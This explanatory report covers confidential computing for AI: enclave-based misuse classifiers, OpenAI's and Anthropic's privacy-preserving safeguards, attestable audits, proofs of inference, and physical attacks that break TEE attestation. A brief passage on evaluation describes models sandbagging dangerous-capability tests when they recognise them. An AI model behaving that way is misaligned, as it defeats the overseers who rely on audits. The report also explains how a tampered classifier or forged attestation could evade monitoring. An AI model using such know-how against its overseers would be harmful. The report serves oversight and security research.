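AI companies examine what users send to look for misuse of their models, such as attempts to plan cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Programs called classifiers automatically sort this text into categories such as harmless and suspicious, and staff can read what the classifiers flag. Private inference conflicts with this practice because it is designed to stop the provider from reading prompts and answers. The same protection that hides a bank's confidential documents from the provider would also hide a thief using the bank's account to build an attack tool.

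The conflict became a commercial problem in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the most sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so a provider that checks each request separately and then deletes it can miss the misuse. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Many customers in regulated industries understood the reasoning but found it difficult to use a model whose provider kept their data.

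### Running the classifier inside the enclave

One way to monitor private inference is to run the classifier in the same enclave as the model. The enclave decrypts the prompt, the model writes an answer, and the classifier checks both. The enclave sends out only the encrypted answer, which goes to the user, and a short alert if the classifier finds something. Attestation can show the user which classifier is running and what it can send out.

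Suppose an alert consists of one of eight categories and one of four severity levels. Counting "no alert", each request can produce 33 signals, or about five bits (log₂ 33 ≈ 5.04). That is far too little to reveal a prompt. However, someone who secretly altered the classifier could encode a 128-bit encryption key in the signals from 26 requests. Users therefore depend on the classifier as well as the hardware, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse monitoring among the things they still have to trust.

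Detecting misuse across several requests is harder. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Someone has to store that information and hold the key to it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, by contrast, deletes everything after each request.

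### One flagged conversation at OpenAI

OpenAI's answer is Private Safety Processing, which it was testing with early customers when it published OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) in August. Suppose a thief steals a bank's access key and spends a week asking a model for pieces of software. Each piece looks ordinary, but together they form a tool for breaking into another company. The system would handle the case like this:

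1. OpenAI's existing automated checks examine each request separately and find nothing wrong.
2. The prompts and answers stay on infrastructure that the bank controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the bank controls.
3. Private Safety Processing examines the related requests together and recognises the pattern.
4. The bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
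5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to take action against the account.
6. The bank investigates using its own records. If it disagrees with OpenAI's decision, it can appeal by choosing to share relevant content.

In this case the bank would probably discover the theft and replace the key. An appeal is more awkward for a customer whose work was legitimate, because the customer may have to reveal confidential material to prove it. A dishonest customer could share only the harmless parts of the conversation. If each alert included a hash of the flagged conversation, OpenAI could check that the customer had submitted the same text, but the August description doesn't mention a hash.

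OpenAI's staff don't see content except when images are flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. US law requires the company to report such material, so it keeps the flagged images for manual review even under zero data retention.

### Which parts OpenAI runs in a TEE

OpenAI introduced Private Intelligence, its privacy programme for business customers, at its DevDay event on 29 September. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's product page, describes two components. Private Inference uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while a model runs, and the other component combines zero data retention with Private Safety Processing.

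On 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service is in alpha and runs in "attested confidential environments". OpenAI was adding capacity for a wider release but had not given a date.

OpenAI's August post on Private Safety Processing doesn't mention TEEs or attestation. The system it describes relies on customers controlling the storage or the keys, which protects the content only while it is in storage. The automated system has to decrypt the content to look for patterns, and on an ordinary server an administrator could then read it without having the key.

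Running Private Safety Processing in a TEE would close this gap. The two components are meant to work alongside each other, but that doesn't mean the monitoring has the same protection as the model. To check, a customer would need to know where the decryption happens, either from the technical white paper that OpenAI promised for September or from an attestation covering the monitoring software.

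### Anthropic's alerts go to the customer

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Customers can keep their prompts and answers in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The systems send their findings to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

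By late November the scheme was in public beta. Pogorelec reports that each alert is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers and can go straight into the customer's security software. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stay within its systems. Only automated systems on the provider's side can access the content, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review it.

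These restrictions are substantial, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's report on the beta mentions a TEE or attestation, so the scheme appears to be a set of storage, encryption and access controls. A customer controls the audit log and can check who opens its storage, but has no hardware-signed proof of what the monitoring software does with the data it reads.

| | OpenAI's Private Inference | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
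|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep OpenAI from reading data while the model runs | Detect misuse across requests | Detect misuse across requests |
| Latest reported stage | Alpha test, November 2026 | Tests with early customers, August 2026 | Public beta, November 2026 |
| Who receives alerts | Not applicable | The customer, with category and severity also going to OpenAI | The customer |
| Documented as using a TEE | Yes | No | No |

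An alert that goes only to the customer is useful if a thief is using the customer's credentials, because the customer has a strong reason to act, but it warns the wrong party if the customer is misusing the model. In that case, OpenAI would at least learn that something serious had happened and could act against the account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a similar signal to its own staff, although its older safeguards for zero data retention still screen individual requests.

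### What automated review can miss

A company can run automated checks on every request, which human reviewers could not do. In a TEE, the approved program could also withhold each answer until the classifier had checked it, and a regulator could confirm this from the attestation and the source code. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, made a similar case in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX. Tetali argued that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access and provide guarantees that are easier to audit than a company's policy. But the talk's abstract also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges, and each is a serious problem for a system that nobody at the provider can inspect.

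Appeals matter because most alerts about rare events are likely to be false. To use invented numbers, suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves serious misuse, and a classifier catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. A reviewer might quickly dismiss many false alarms by reading the conversations, but couldn't do so from the label "cyber, high severity" alone.

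The usual reply is that the customer's staff can review the alerts, and they often know more about the context. A bank, for example, knows whether it has hired someone to test its security. Anthropic accepts that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but says customers wanted their own people to do it. Many of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to staff the queue of alerts. A large bank can probably afford this more easily than a small company.

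New kinds of misuse are harder to detect, because a classifier looks for patterns its developers have thought of, while a person reading the traffic may notice something that doesn't fit any existing category. Anthropic retains prompts and answers from its consumer plans, and its staff could use these to improve the classifiers that run on private traffic. This helps only if attackers use the same methods in both places, and a careful attacker would have good reason to prefer an account that nobody at the provider can read. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed how long its rolling window is, so outsiders can't tell whether an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the work over a longer period.

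Once developers learn of a new method, they have to update the classifier. If the hardware measures the classifier, users' devices won't connect after an update until someone approves the new version. A thorough review could take weeks, during which the new method would go undetected, but a quick one might miss a change that made the classifier search for something else, such as criticism of the company.

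A developer could reduce this problem by separating the classifier from the program that controls what leaves the enclave. Reviewers would approve the controlling program once, including its fixed list of alerts and its limit on how often it can send them. The developer could then replace the classifier's weights without a new approval. A bad update might miss misuse or raise false alarms, but it couldn't send out a whole prompt in one alert. Publishing every version of the classifier would make abuse easier to detect, but would also let attackers practise evading the classifier.

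### Protecting the weights from thieves

The hardware that hides prompts from a provider can also hide a model's weights from thieves. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, presents a reference design that can do both. The paper doesn't describe a service that Anthropic was running.

In this design, protecting users and protecting weights are independent goals. For example, a cloud company could decrypt a user's prompt and pass it to an enclave that holds the model. The enclave would keep the weights safe from the cloud company, but the company could still read the prompt. To hide the prompt as well, the user's device has to encrypt it so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

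The design centres on a loader, a program that fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them inside the enclave and runs the model. It gets the decryption key only after passing an attestation check, as in the key-release systems described earlier. The loader contains no secrets, so the model's owner, the cloud company and users can all read its code.

The same loader can run many models, so it rarely needs to change. This is convenient for developers, but a regulator would also need a record of the weights' hash to know which model was running.

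Pattern Labs and Anthropic also require that the program do nothing with prompts or weights beyond what inference strictly needs. Read literally, this rule would prohibit a misuse classifier, since a model can answer without one. Monitoring would therefore need an explicit exception, which users could examine in the loader's code.

Whoever controls the key to the weights can decide which software may run the model. The paper compares three places to keep that key:

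| Location | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | Often has built-in support for attestation | Someone who takes over an administrator's account could change the rules and decrypt the weights |
| The model owner's own machine | A thief with access to the cloud account can't change the rules | The owner has to build a secure key service and connect to it over an outside network |
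| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | Hard to build, especially if the enclave has no permanent storage |

A RAND report on securing model weights defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that they need protection from the most capable attackers, including nation states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these levels effectively require keeping the key inside the TEE. They also require audited, signed code and protection against physical attacks, which many current TEEs only partly provide. Irregular notes that the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing for these levels where available. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, so the two sources aren't independent.

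Encrypting the weights during inference doesn't help if a thief can steal an unencrypted copy from elsewhere, such as an insecure backup or a copy left over from training. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore suggest that even the developer's staff might have no direct access to the weights. The developer could train the model inside a TEE, or train it on well-secured ordinary servers and destroy the unencrypted copy afterwards.

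Protecting the weights also makes misuse monitoring harder to evade. A thief or a cloud administrator with a usable copy of the model could run it without a classifier. If the decryption key is available only to software that includes the classifier, neither can run the model from its encrypted weights without monitoring.

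## Attestable Audits of AI models

Attestable Audits is a protocol for testing an AI model inside a TEE, so that the developer keeps its weights secret and the auditor keeps its questions secret. Four computer scientists at the University of Cambridge proposed it in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The hardware signs the score together with hashes of the model and the test, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one that earned the score. (Imamura's similarly named scheme audits source code instead.)

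Outside testing normally forces one side to take a risk. If the auditor sends its questions through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them, and they could end up in a later model's training data. If the developer hands over the weights, someone could steal or leak them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret. In either case, the public has no proof that the company serves the model the auditor tested. Kang's group also found this gap in live services.

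### How an audit runs

The protocol uses hashes as commitments. Publishing a file's hash commits its owner to that exact file without revealing the contents.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. A fresh enclave starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation with its public key.
3. After checking the attestation, the developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the test code and questions, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
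4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox. This keeps the developer's and auditor's code from interfering with the program that records the hashes.
5. The test code produces one overall score. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and the hashes, and the enclave sends it to a public transparency log.
6. When the company serves the model, another enclave downloads that statement and includes it in its own attestation. The developer loads the weights, and the enclave stops if their hash differs from the audited one.
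7. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed record that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score. A user who gets a harmful answer can give this record to the regulator.

Suppose the audited model has the hash 482 and the company secretly switches to a cheaper one with the hash 518. The serving enclave will not load the cheaper model because its hash doesn't match. The company could still run that model on an ordinary server, so the user's app also has to reject any server without a valid attestation.

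| Party | Learns | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The score and the test's hash | The questions and test code |
| Auditor | The score and the model's hash | The weights |
| Regulator | The questions, test code and score | The weights |
| User | The score, the hashes and their own answers | The weights and the questions |
| Cloud company | The size and timing of encrypted traffic | The weights, questions and prompts |

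Limiting the output to one score matters because the auditor's code can read the weights while it runs, and could leak them a piece at a time through longer outputs. The protocol doesn't stop users from learning about the model by sending it many carefully chosen prompts.

All parties have to trust the TEE's maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so each verifier can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a score harder to fake, but it exposes the weights and questions to more hardware, and one compromised TEE would be enough to leak them.

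### The prototype on Amazon's servers

The researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for its rented servers. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with each weight compressed to four bits to save memory. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; a summarisation test; and ToxicChat, which checks for toxic answers. They then repeated the tests without an enclave, on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

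| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave didn't noticeably change the results. With 500 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the differences among the three CPU runs could easily be due to chance. The GPU run scored higher mainly because it used the uncompressed model and different context settings.

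The enclave run cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core run. Most of the extra cost came from renting a machine twice as large, since the host reserves some of the cores and memory. The enclave run was only about 10% slower.

The paper also gives a figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that is the ratio between its prices for the ordinary CPU run ($2.61) and the GPU run ($0.12). The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Almost all of that gap comes from running a language model on a CPU, which the prototype had to do because its enclaves had no GPU. At these speeds, a million-token test would take more than six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

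Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but the overhead in later measurements is far lower. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites an overhead of under 7% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for one with 70 billion. A 7% overhead would raise the GPU price in the table from 12 cents to about 13. The Cambridge paper also warned that confidential computing didn't work across several GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid have since run models on eight at once.

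Compressing the model created another problem, because a company would want to serve the full version. In an optional first step, an enclave compresses the full model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. The researchers suggest that others could then accept the audit of the small version as an approximation of an audit of the full one. However, the statement proves only where the small model came from, and the scores show that compression can change a model's behaviour. A confidential GPU with enough memory avoids the problem because the full model can be tested on it.

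### Trials with real developers and evaluators

The first trial of a similar idea took place in 2024. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small experiment by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. They used the early language model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset as public stand-ins for the secrets. The computation took just over a minute, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

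Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial model with private weights, for two tests in summer 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second test with its own private prompts about harms specific to Singapore. Both tests used OpenMined's PySyft software in a confidential virtual machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100.

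Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's grading code may too, so neither side could read all of the other's code before approving it. The Cambridge prototype avoided this problem by using an open model. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. A program confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over the network, so the evaluator can be confident that the hidden code won't leak its questions. The enclave runs nothing until both sides approve.

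The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Gemini depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so some of the code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also can't rebuild the exact operating system that ran in the enclave, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

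Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The pilot protects well against prompts accidentally leaking into training data. It is weaker evidence against deliberate cheating, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped check the attestation.

The pilot also produced no public score. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test, and it then gave Google a confidential report. Trask and colleagues describe no step linking the tested weights to the version Google serves to customers, so the pilot covered the confidential test but not the later check by users.

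Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, had been on general release for about a year, and fitted on one GPU, although Google calls it "frontier class". There appears to be no public record of a test like this on any developer's most capable model. The next planned step is to spread the work over many linked GPUs.

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They put the computing overhead at under 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's earlier H100 measurements. The legal and review work could become a problem as audits become compulsory. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research.

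Work in other fields may help make attestable audits routine. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a similar service now tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### Cryptographic proofs instead of trusted chips

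Unlike a TEE, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. The developer commits to its model's weights, then attaches a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds.

Producing the proof takes the most computation. *DiFR* (November 2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. The estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, but newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. The table combines figures collected by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* with figures from Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026). The comparison is rough because the systems use different hardware and security settings.

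| Proof system | Model | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | About 0.34 seconds per token at best | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLMPoT | Largest model tested | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* |
| FlashProve | A large model on H100s | 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt normally | Song |
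| Attestable (a company) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | About 0.02 seconds per token | Xia and colleagues |

*Sable* (2026) gives rates that make it possible to estimate the cost of a whole audit. FlashProve needs about 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model uses, and zkLLM needs 30.2. For a million-token test of an eight-billion-parameter model, FlashProve's rate gives:

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ × 0.56 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 4,480 seconds

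That is about 75 minutes, compared with 67 hours at zkLLM's rate. An auditor could wait 75 minutes for a one-off test. Proving every answer in a live service is harder, although Attestable's result suggests that this may become practical too.

Some methods save time by proving less. Song checks random samples of the computation. If half of the computation is wrong, k random checks all miss it with probability 0.5ᵏ. The design makes 105 checks in each of three categories, enough to catch a provider even if it retries a false proof an enormous number of times. But with these settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, but it relies on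 weaker assumptions and its proofs include some of the model's weights.

These proofs also require whoever produces them to have both the weights and the questions, which is a problem for confidential audits that faster hardware won't fix. If the developer produces the proof, it sees the test. Committing to the weights first would stop the developer from training for that particular audit, but the auditor couldn't safely reuse the questions. TEEs are therefore better for keeping the test secret, while proofs are better for showing that a later answer came from the audited model.

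### From the tested model to the product

A signed score can be genuine and still be weak evidence of safety. In ToxicChat, only 1.78% of prompts are attempts to bypass a model's safety training, so a sample of 500 would contain about nine. A model could score well overall while complying with most of them. Because the questions are secret, the public also has to rely on the auditor and regulator to choose a good test.

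Developers may also test many versions and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4, according to MINT Research. A public log would reveal this only if it listed every audit that started, including any the developer stopped early.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For example, it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Attestation can't detect this, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) evaluated ten methods for finding models that sandbag.

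Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that testing only the finished model can miss warning signs that appear during training and later disappear, so it wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions too. MINT Research reports that this would require large amounts of the models' written reasoning, which developers regard as sensitive. An enclave could protect that material, but auditors would need to see more than one overall score.

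The product may also include much more than the audited weights. A company can add hidden instructions, shorten the conversation history, limit the model's reasoning time, or connect the model to a web browser and other tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that an AI agent's abilities can depend as much on this surrounding software as on the model. A model that passed a test of its written answers could therefore be much more dangerous once it can run programs. The serving enclave's measurement could cover the added software, but the audit score would be relevant only if the auditor had tested the model with the same additions.

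Fine-tuning is easier to detect because it changes the weights and therefore their hash. An enclave could sign a statement that the new model came from the audited one. But even a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safety training, so the new version needs its own test. With confidential GPUs, repeating a million-token test on a model as small as the prototype's would cost little more than a dollar, and the questions would stay secret. The auditor would have to limit the number of runs, or the developer could use the scores from many slightly different versions to tune the model to the test without seeing the questions.

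## When the monitored party holds the hardware

Every system described so far relies on the chip to sign an accurate report. Chip makers designed server TEEs mainly for customers who rent a machine from a cloud company and want protection from the company's other tenants and its administrators. Under a regulation or treaty, the monitored party may instead own the building, hire the guards and keep the chips for years.

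A cloud company usually wants its own security to work, because it would lose business if its cameras and locked cages failed to protect customers from a rogue employee. These measures are of little use to an inspector who suspects the company itself. Gloria Z contrasts a cloud provider that cuts corners for commercial reasons with a government that wants to train models in secret. The government may have access to the machines long before inspectors arrive, and may also have a large intelligence service and influence over chip makers.

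The security blog Unmitigated Risk points out that Intel first designed SGX for PCs, where the adversary was the machine's owner. That owner stood to gain only one film or decryption key from an attack, whereas a government hiding a training run would have far more to gain and could spend far more.

### What the chip makers exclude

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design their TEEs to resist malicious software on the host, including the hypervisor. AMD released a fix after researchers found that a hypervisor could corrupt data inside a confidential virtual machine, according to the company's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

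The companies promise much less protection against physical attacks. According to Intel's technical note on memory encryption (2025), the method in its servers gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access and doesn't protect against altered or replayed data. AMD puts physical attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model altogether. NVIDIA doesn't promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks on its GPUs.

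Protection against side channels is also incomplete. Researchers reported in 2026 that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from TDX virtual machines, and Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) left the fix to software inside the TEE. AMD's *SNPeek* treats known side channels as out of scope, although AMD has added some relevant protections to its Zen 5 processors.

Three recent attacks required physical access to the server. Battering RAM (2025) broke the confidentiality and integrity of SGX's memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that TEE.fail (2025) broke the confidentiality of Intel's and AMD's encrypted memory, which exposed attestation keys. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop, which broke the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, including its launch measurement. DDRop required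 control of the host's software as well as brief physical access.

Intel decided not to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, for Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the later finding doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that researchers compromised encrypted data but says AMD plans no mitigations. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a related finding.

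Customers could easily miss these exclusions. According to the press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, all three chip makers promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a top threat. Moore, a security expert with more than 30 years of experience, told the reporter he found it surprising that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

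A regulator who uses one of these TEEs to monitor the owner of the building is therefore relying on protection that the TEE's maker has said it doesn't provide.

### Why server memory lacks freshness

The main gap is freshness, the assurance that the data a processor reads from memory are the latest it wrote there. Suppose the approved software on server A keeps a running total of the computing power it has used. If the memory returned last week's total, the software would publish too low a figure, and server A's measurement would still be 639.

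Apple's Secure Enclave has replay protection for its small region of memory. The first version of SGX had it too, but initially offered only 128 megabytes of protected memory. A server may need to protect thousands of times as much.

For example, suppose a server divides one terabyte into blocks of 64 bytes and stores a 16-byte tag and number with each. (These sizes are illustrative.) The number of blocks is:

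2⁴⁰ / 2⁶ = 2³⁴ ≈ 17 billion

The tags and numbers alone would take another 256 gigabytes. An integrity tree that joined values in pairs would need 34 levels, compared with 21 for 128 megabytes. Joining eight values at a time would reduce the 34 levels to 12, and the processor could keep part of the tree in its own fast memory, but many reads and writes would still require extra accesses to the memory chips.

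Memory encryption in these servers has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes of traffic per second, according to a post by Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. Chip makers therefore chose a method that stores no tags and adds no randomness to each write.

Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models have an optional mode with cryptographic integrity checks. Intel says this mode can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But integrity checks alone don't guarantee that the data is current, because an old block still matches its old tag.

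### Why a forged report is worse than a leaked secret

A user of private inference mainly fears that someone will read their prompts, whereas a regulator usually has no secrets of its own on the operator's machine and needs the attestation report to be true.

Leaking an attestation key does broader damage than leaking a prompt, because it undermines every report that someone could have signed with the key. The operator could use the key to make server B report 639 and still pass the inspector's checks. If the inspector didn't know when the operator had obtained the key, earlier reports would become doubtful too. TEE.fail demonstrated GPU workloads that passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside a TEE.

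Intel suggests that a platform's owner can show which machines it controls, and therefore which physical protections apply to them. *TEE Anchor* also proposes a proof of ownership. Meta told the press that WhatsApp has protections that would stop an attacker from using TEE.fail to impersonate its servers. These measures help protect users from a stranger with a stolen key, but they are much less useful to a regulator investigating Meta itself.

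### Why a rival state may refuse the chip maker's keys

An operator might not need to extract a key if the chip maker helped it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and each certifies the keys in its own chips. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on hardware companies based in the same country.

American inspectors checking a Chinese data centre full of NVIDIA GPUs might trust NVIDIA's certificates. Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre would have to consider whether the US government had made NVIDIA certify a false key. China might object to the American inspection too, since someone who can certify keys could fabricate evidence of a violation as well as hide one.

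Governments on friendly terms can have similar concerns. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes trust in the hardware manufacturer as a remaining problem for confidential computing, which is important to Europe's plans for a sovereign cloud.

A chip maker's secrets can also leak without its cooperation. In March 2026 a researcher extracted a root key for SGX from an older Intel processor, according to Unmitigated Risk. The key is in the chip's fuses, so Intel can't replace it with a software update.

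### Possible remedies

These remedies address different parts of the problem, and some already exist in other products:

| Remedy | What it addresses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and inspections | Physical access that nobody notices | Established in nuclear inspections, but would need adapting to data centres |
| Enclosures that erase keys | Attempts to open the hardware | On sale for small security modules since the 1990s, still at the research stage for AI chips |
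| Replay-protected memory | Outdated data | Used in phones and early SGX, but missing from current large-memory server TEEs |
| Key revocation | Keys that someone knows are compromised | In use |
| Several independent roots of trust | Forgery by a single chip maker | In use in Apple's service on Google's servers |
| Open security chips | Flaws hidden in closed designs | In some commercial products |

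Ansari argues that hardware for governance should be tamper-evident, but doesn't have to be completely tamper-proof. This standard is similar to the one in International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nuclear inspections, where inspectors put seals on equipment and return to check whether anyone has broken them.

Inspectors could seal AI servers too, but the seals would have to stay on continuously because even brief access can be enough to tamper with the hardware. Technicians often need to open servers to replace failed parts, so an inspector would have to attend the repair or check the machine afterwards. Inspectors would also need evidence that nobody had tampered with the hardware before they sealed it.

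Some devices respond to tampering without an inspector present. IBM's 4758, a security module from the late 1990s, erased its keys if someone opened or drilled into its case or exposed it to extreme temperatures. An AI server is much harder to enclose this way because it produces far more heat and exchanges far more data with other machines.

Ansari reviews a design that would put a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip. The processor would be easier to protect than security features spread across the chip, but it would be a single point of failure. The published proposals don't establish how much it would slow the AI chip. An alternative design puts thousands of small security blocks across the chip, which provides redundancy but leaves each block physically exposed.

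*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reported in November that AMD was building protection into the back of its silicon. The work appears to concern FPGAs, chips that customers can reconfigure, rather than the server processors that run SEV-SNP. Protecting the silicon also wouldn't secure the connection to separate memory chips.

Chip makers could offer full replay protection to customers willing to accept less speed and capacity. They could also protect only the records that the attestation depends on. This would reduce speed and capacity much less, but an approved program could still read outdated data of its own, such as the total in server A's log.

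Revocation works only after someone discovers that a key is compromised, and even then it can be slow. Unmitigated Risk cites a 2022 finding that vulnerable SGX machines kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed the flaws. If a flaw exposed the keys in a whole generation of chips, revoking those keys would leave the regulator without hardware evidence until the operator replaced the chips.

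Two rival states could adapt Apple's two-vendor rule by each adding a security chip to the same server and accepting only reports that both chips had signed. But the operator would still have both chips in its building and could try to extract both keys.

Gloria Z also suggests physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny variations in its manufacture. They could reduce the need to trust a company to generate and store the chip's key, but someone would still have to record which identities belong to genuine chips.

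OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for security chips or components that can act as a root of trust. Outsiders can inspect them, and some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. The proposal for a guarantee processor recommends using one of the two. But outsiders can't tell from an open design whether the factory followed it, and Gloria Z notes that manufacturing and supply chains are still quite opaque. An open root of trust also wouldn't let outsiders inspect the design of the much larger processor that isolates and encrypts the server's memory.

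### Whether the problems are fixable

Gloria Z thinks most of the security problems are fixable. Years of adversarial testing could steadily remove the easier physical and side-channel attacks. Open chip designs, and designs that give up some speed for security, need effort and commercial support more than new ideas. AI can help researchers find flaws faster, though it also makes attackers more capable.

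There is some evidence that chip makers will address flaws outside their stated threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that required physical access and was outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD released updates for it in December 2025.

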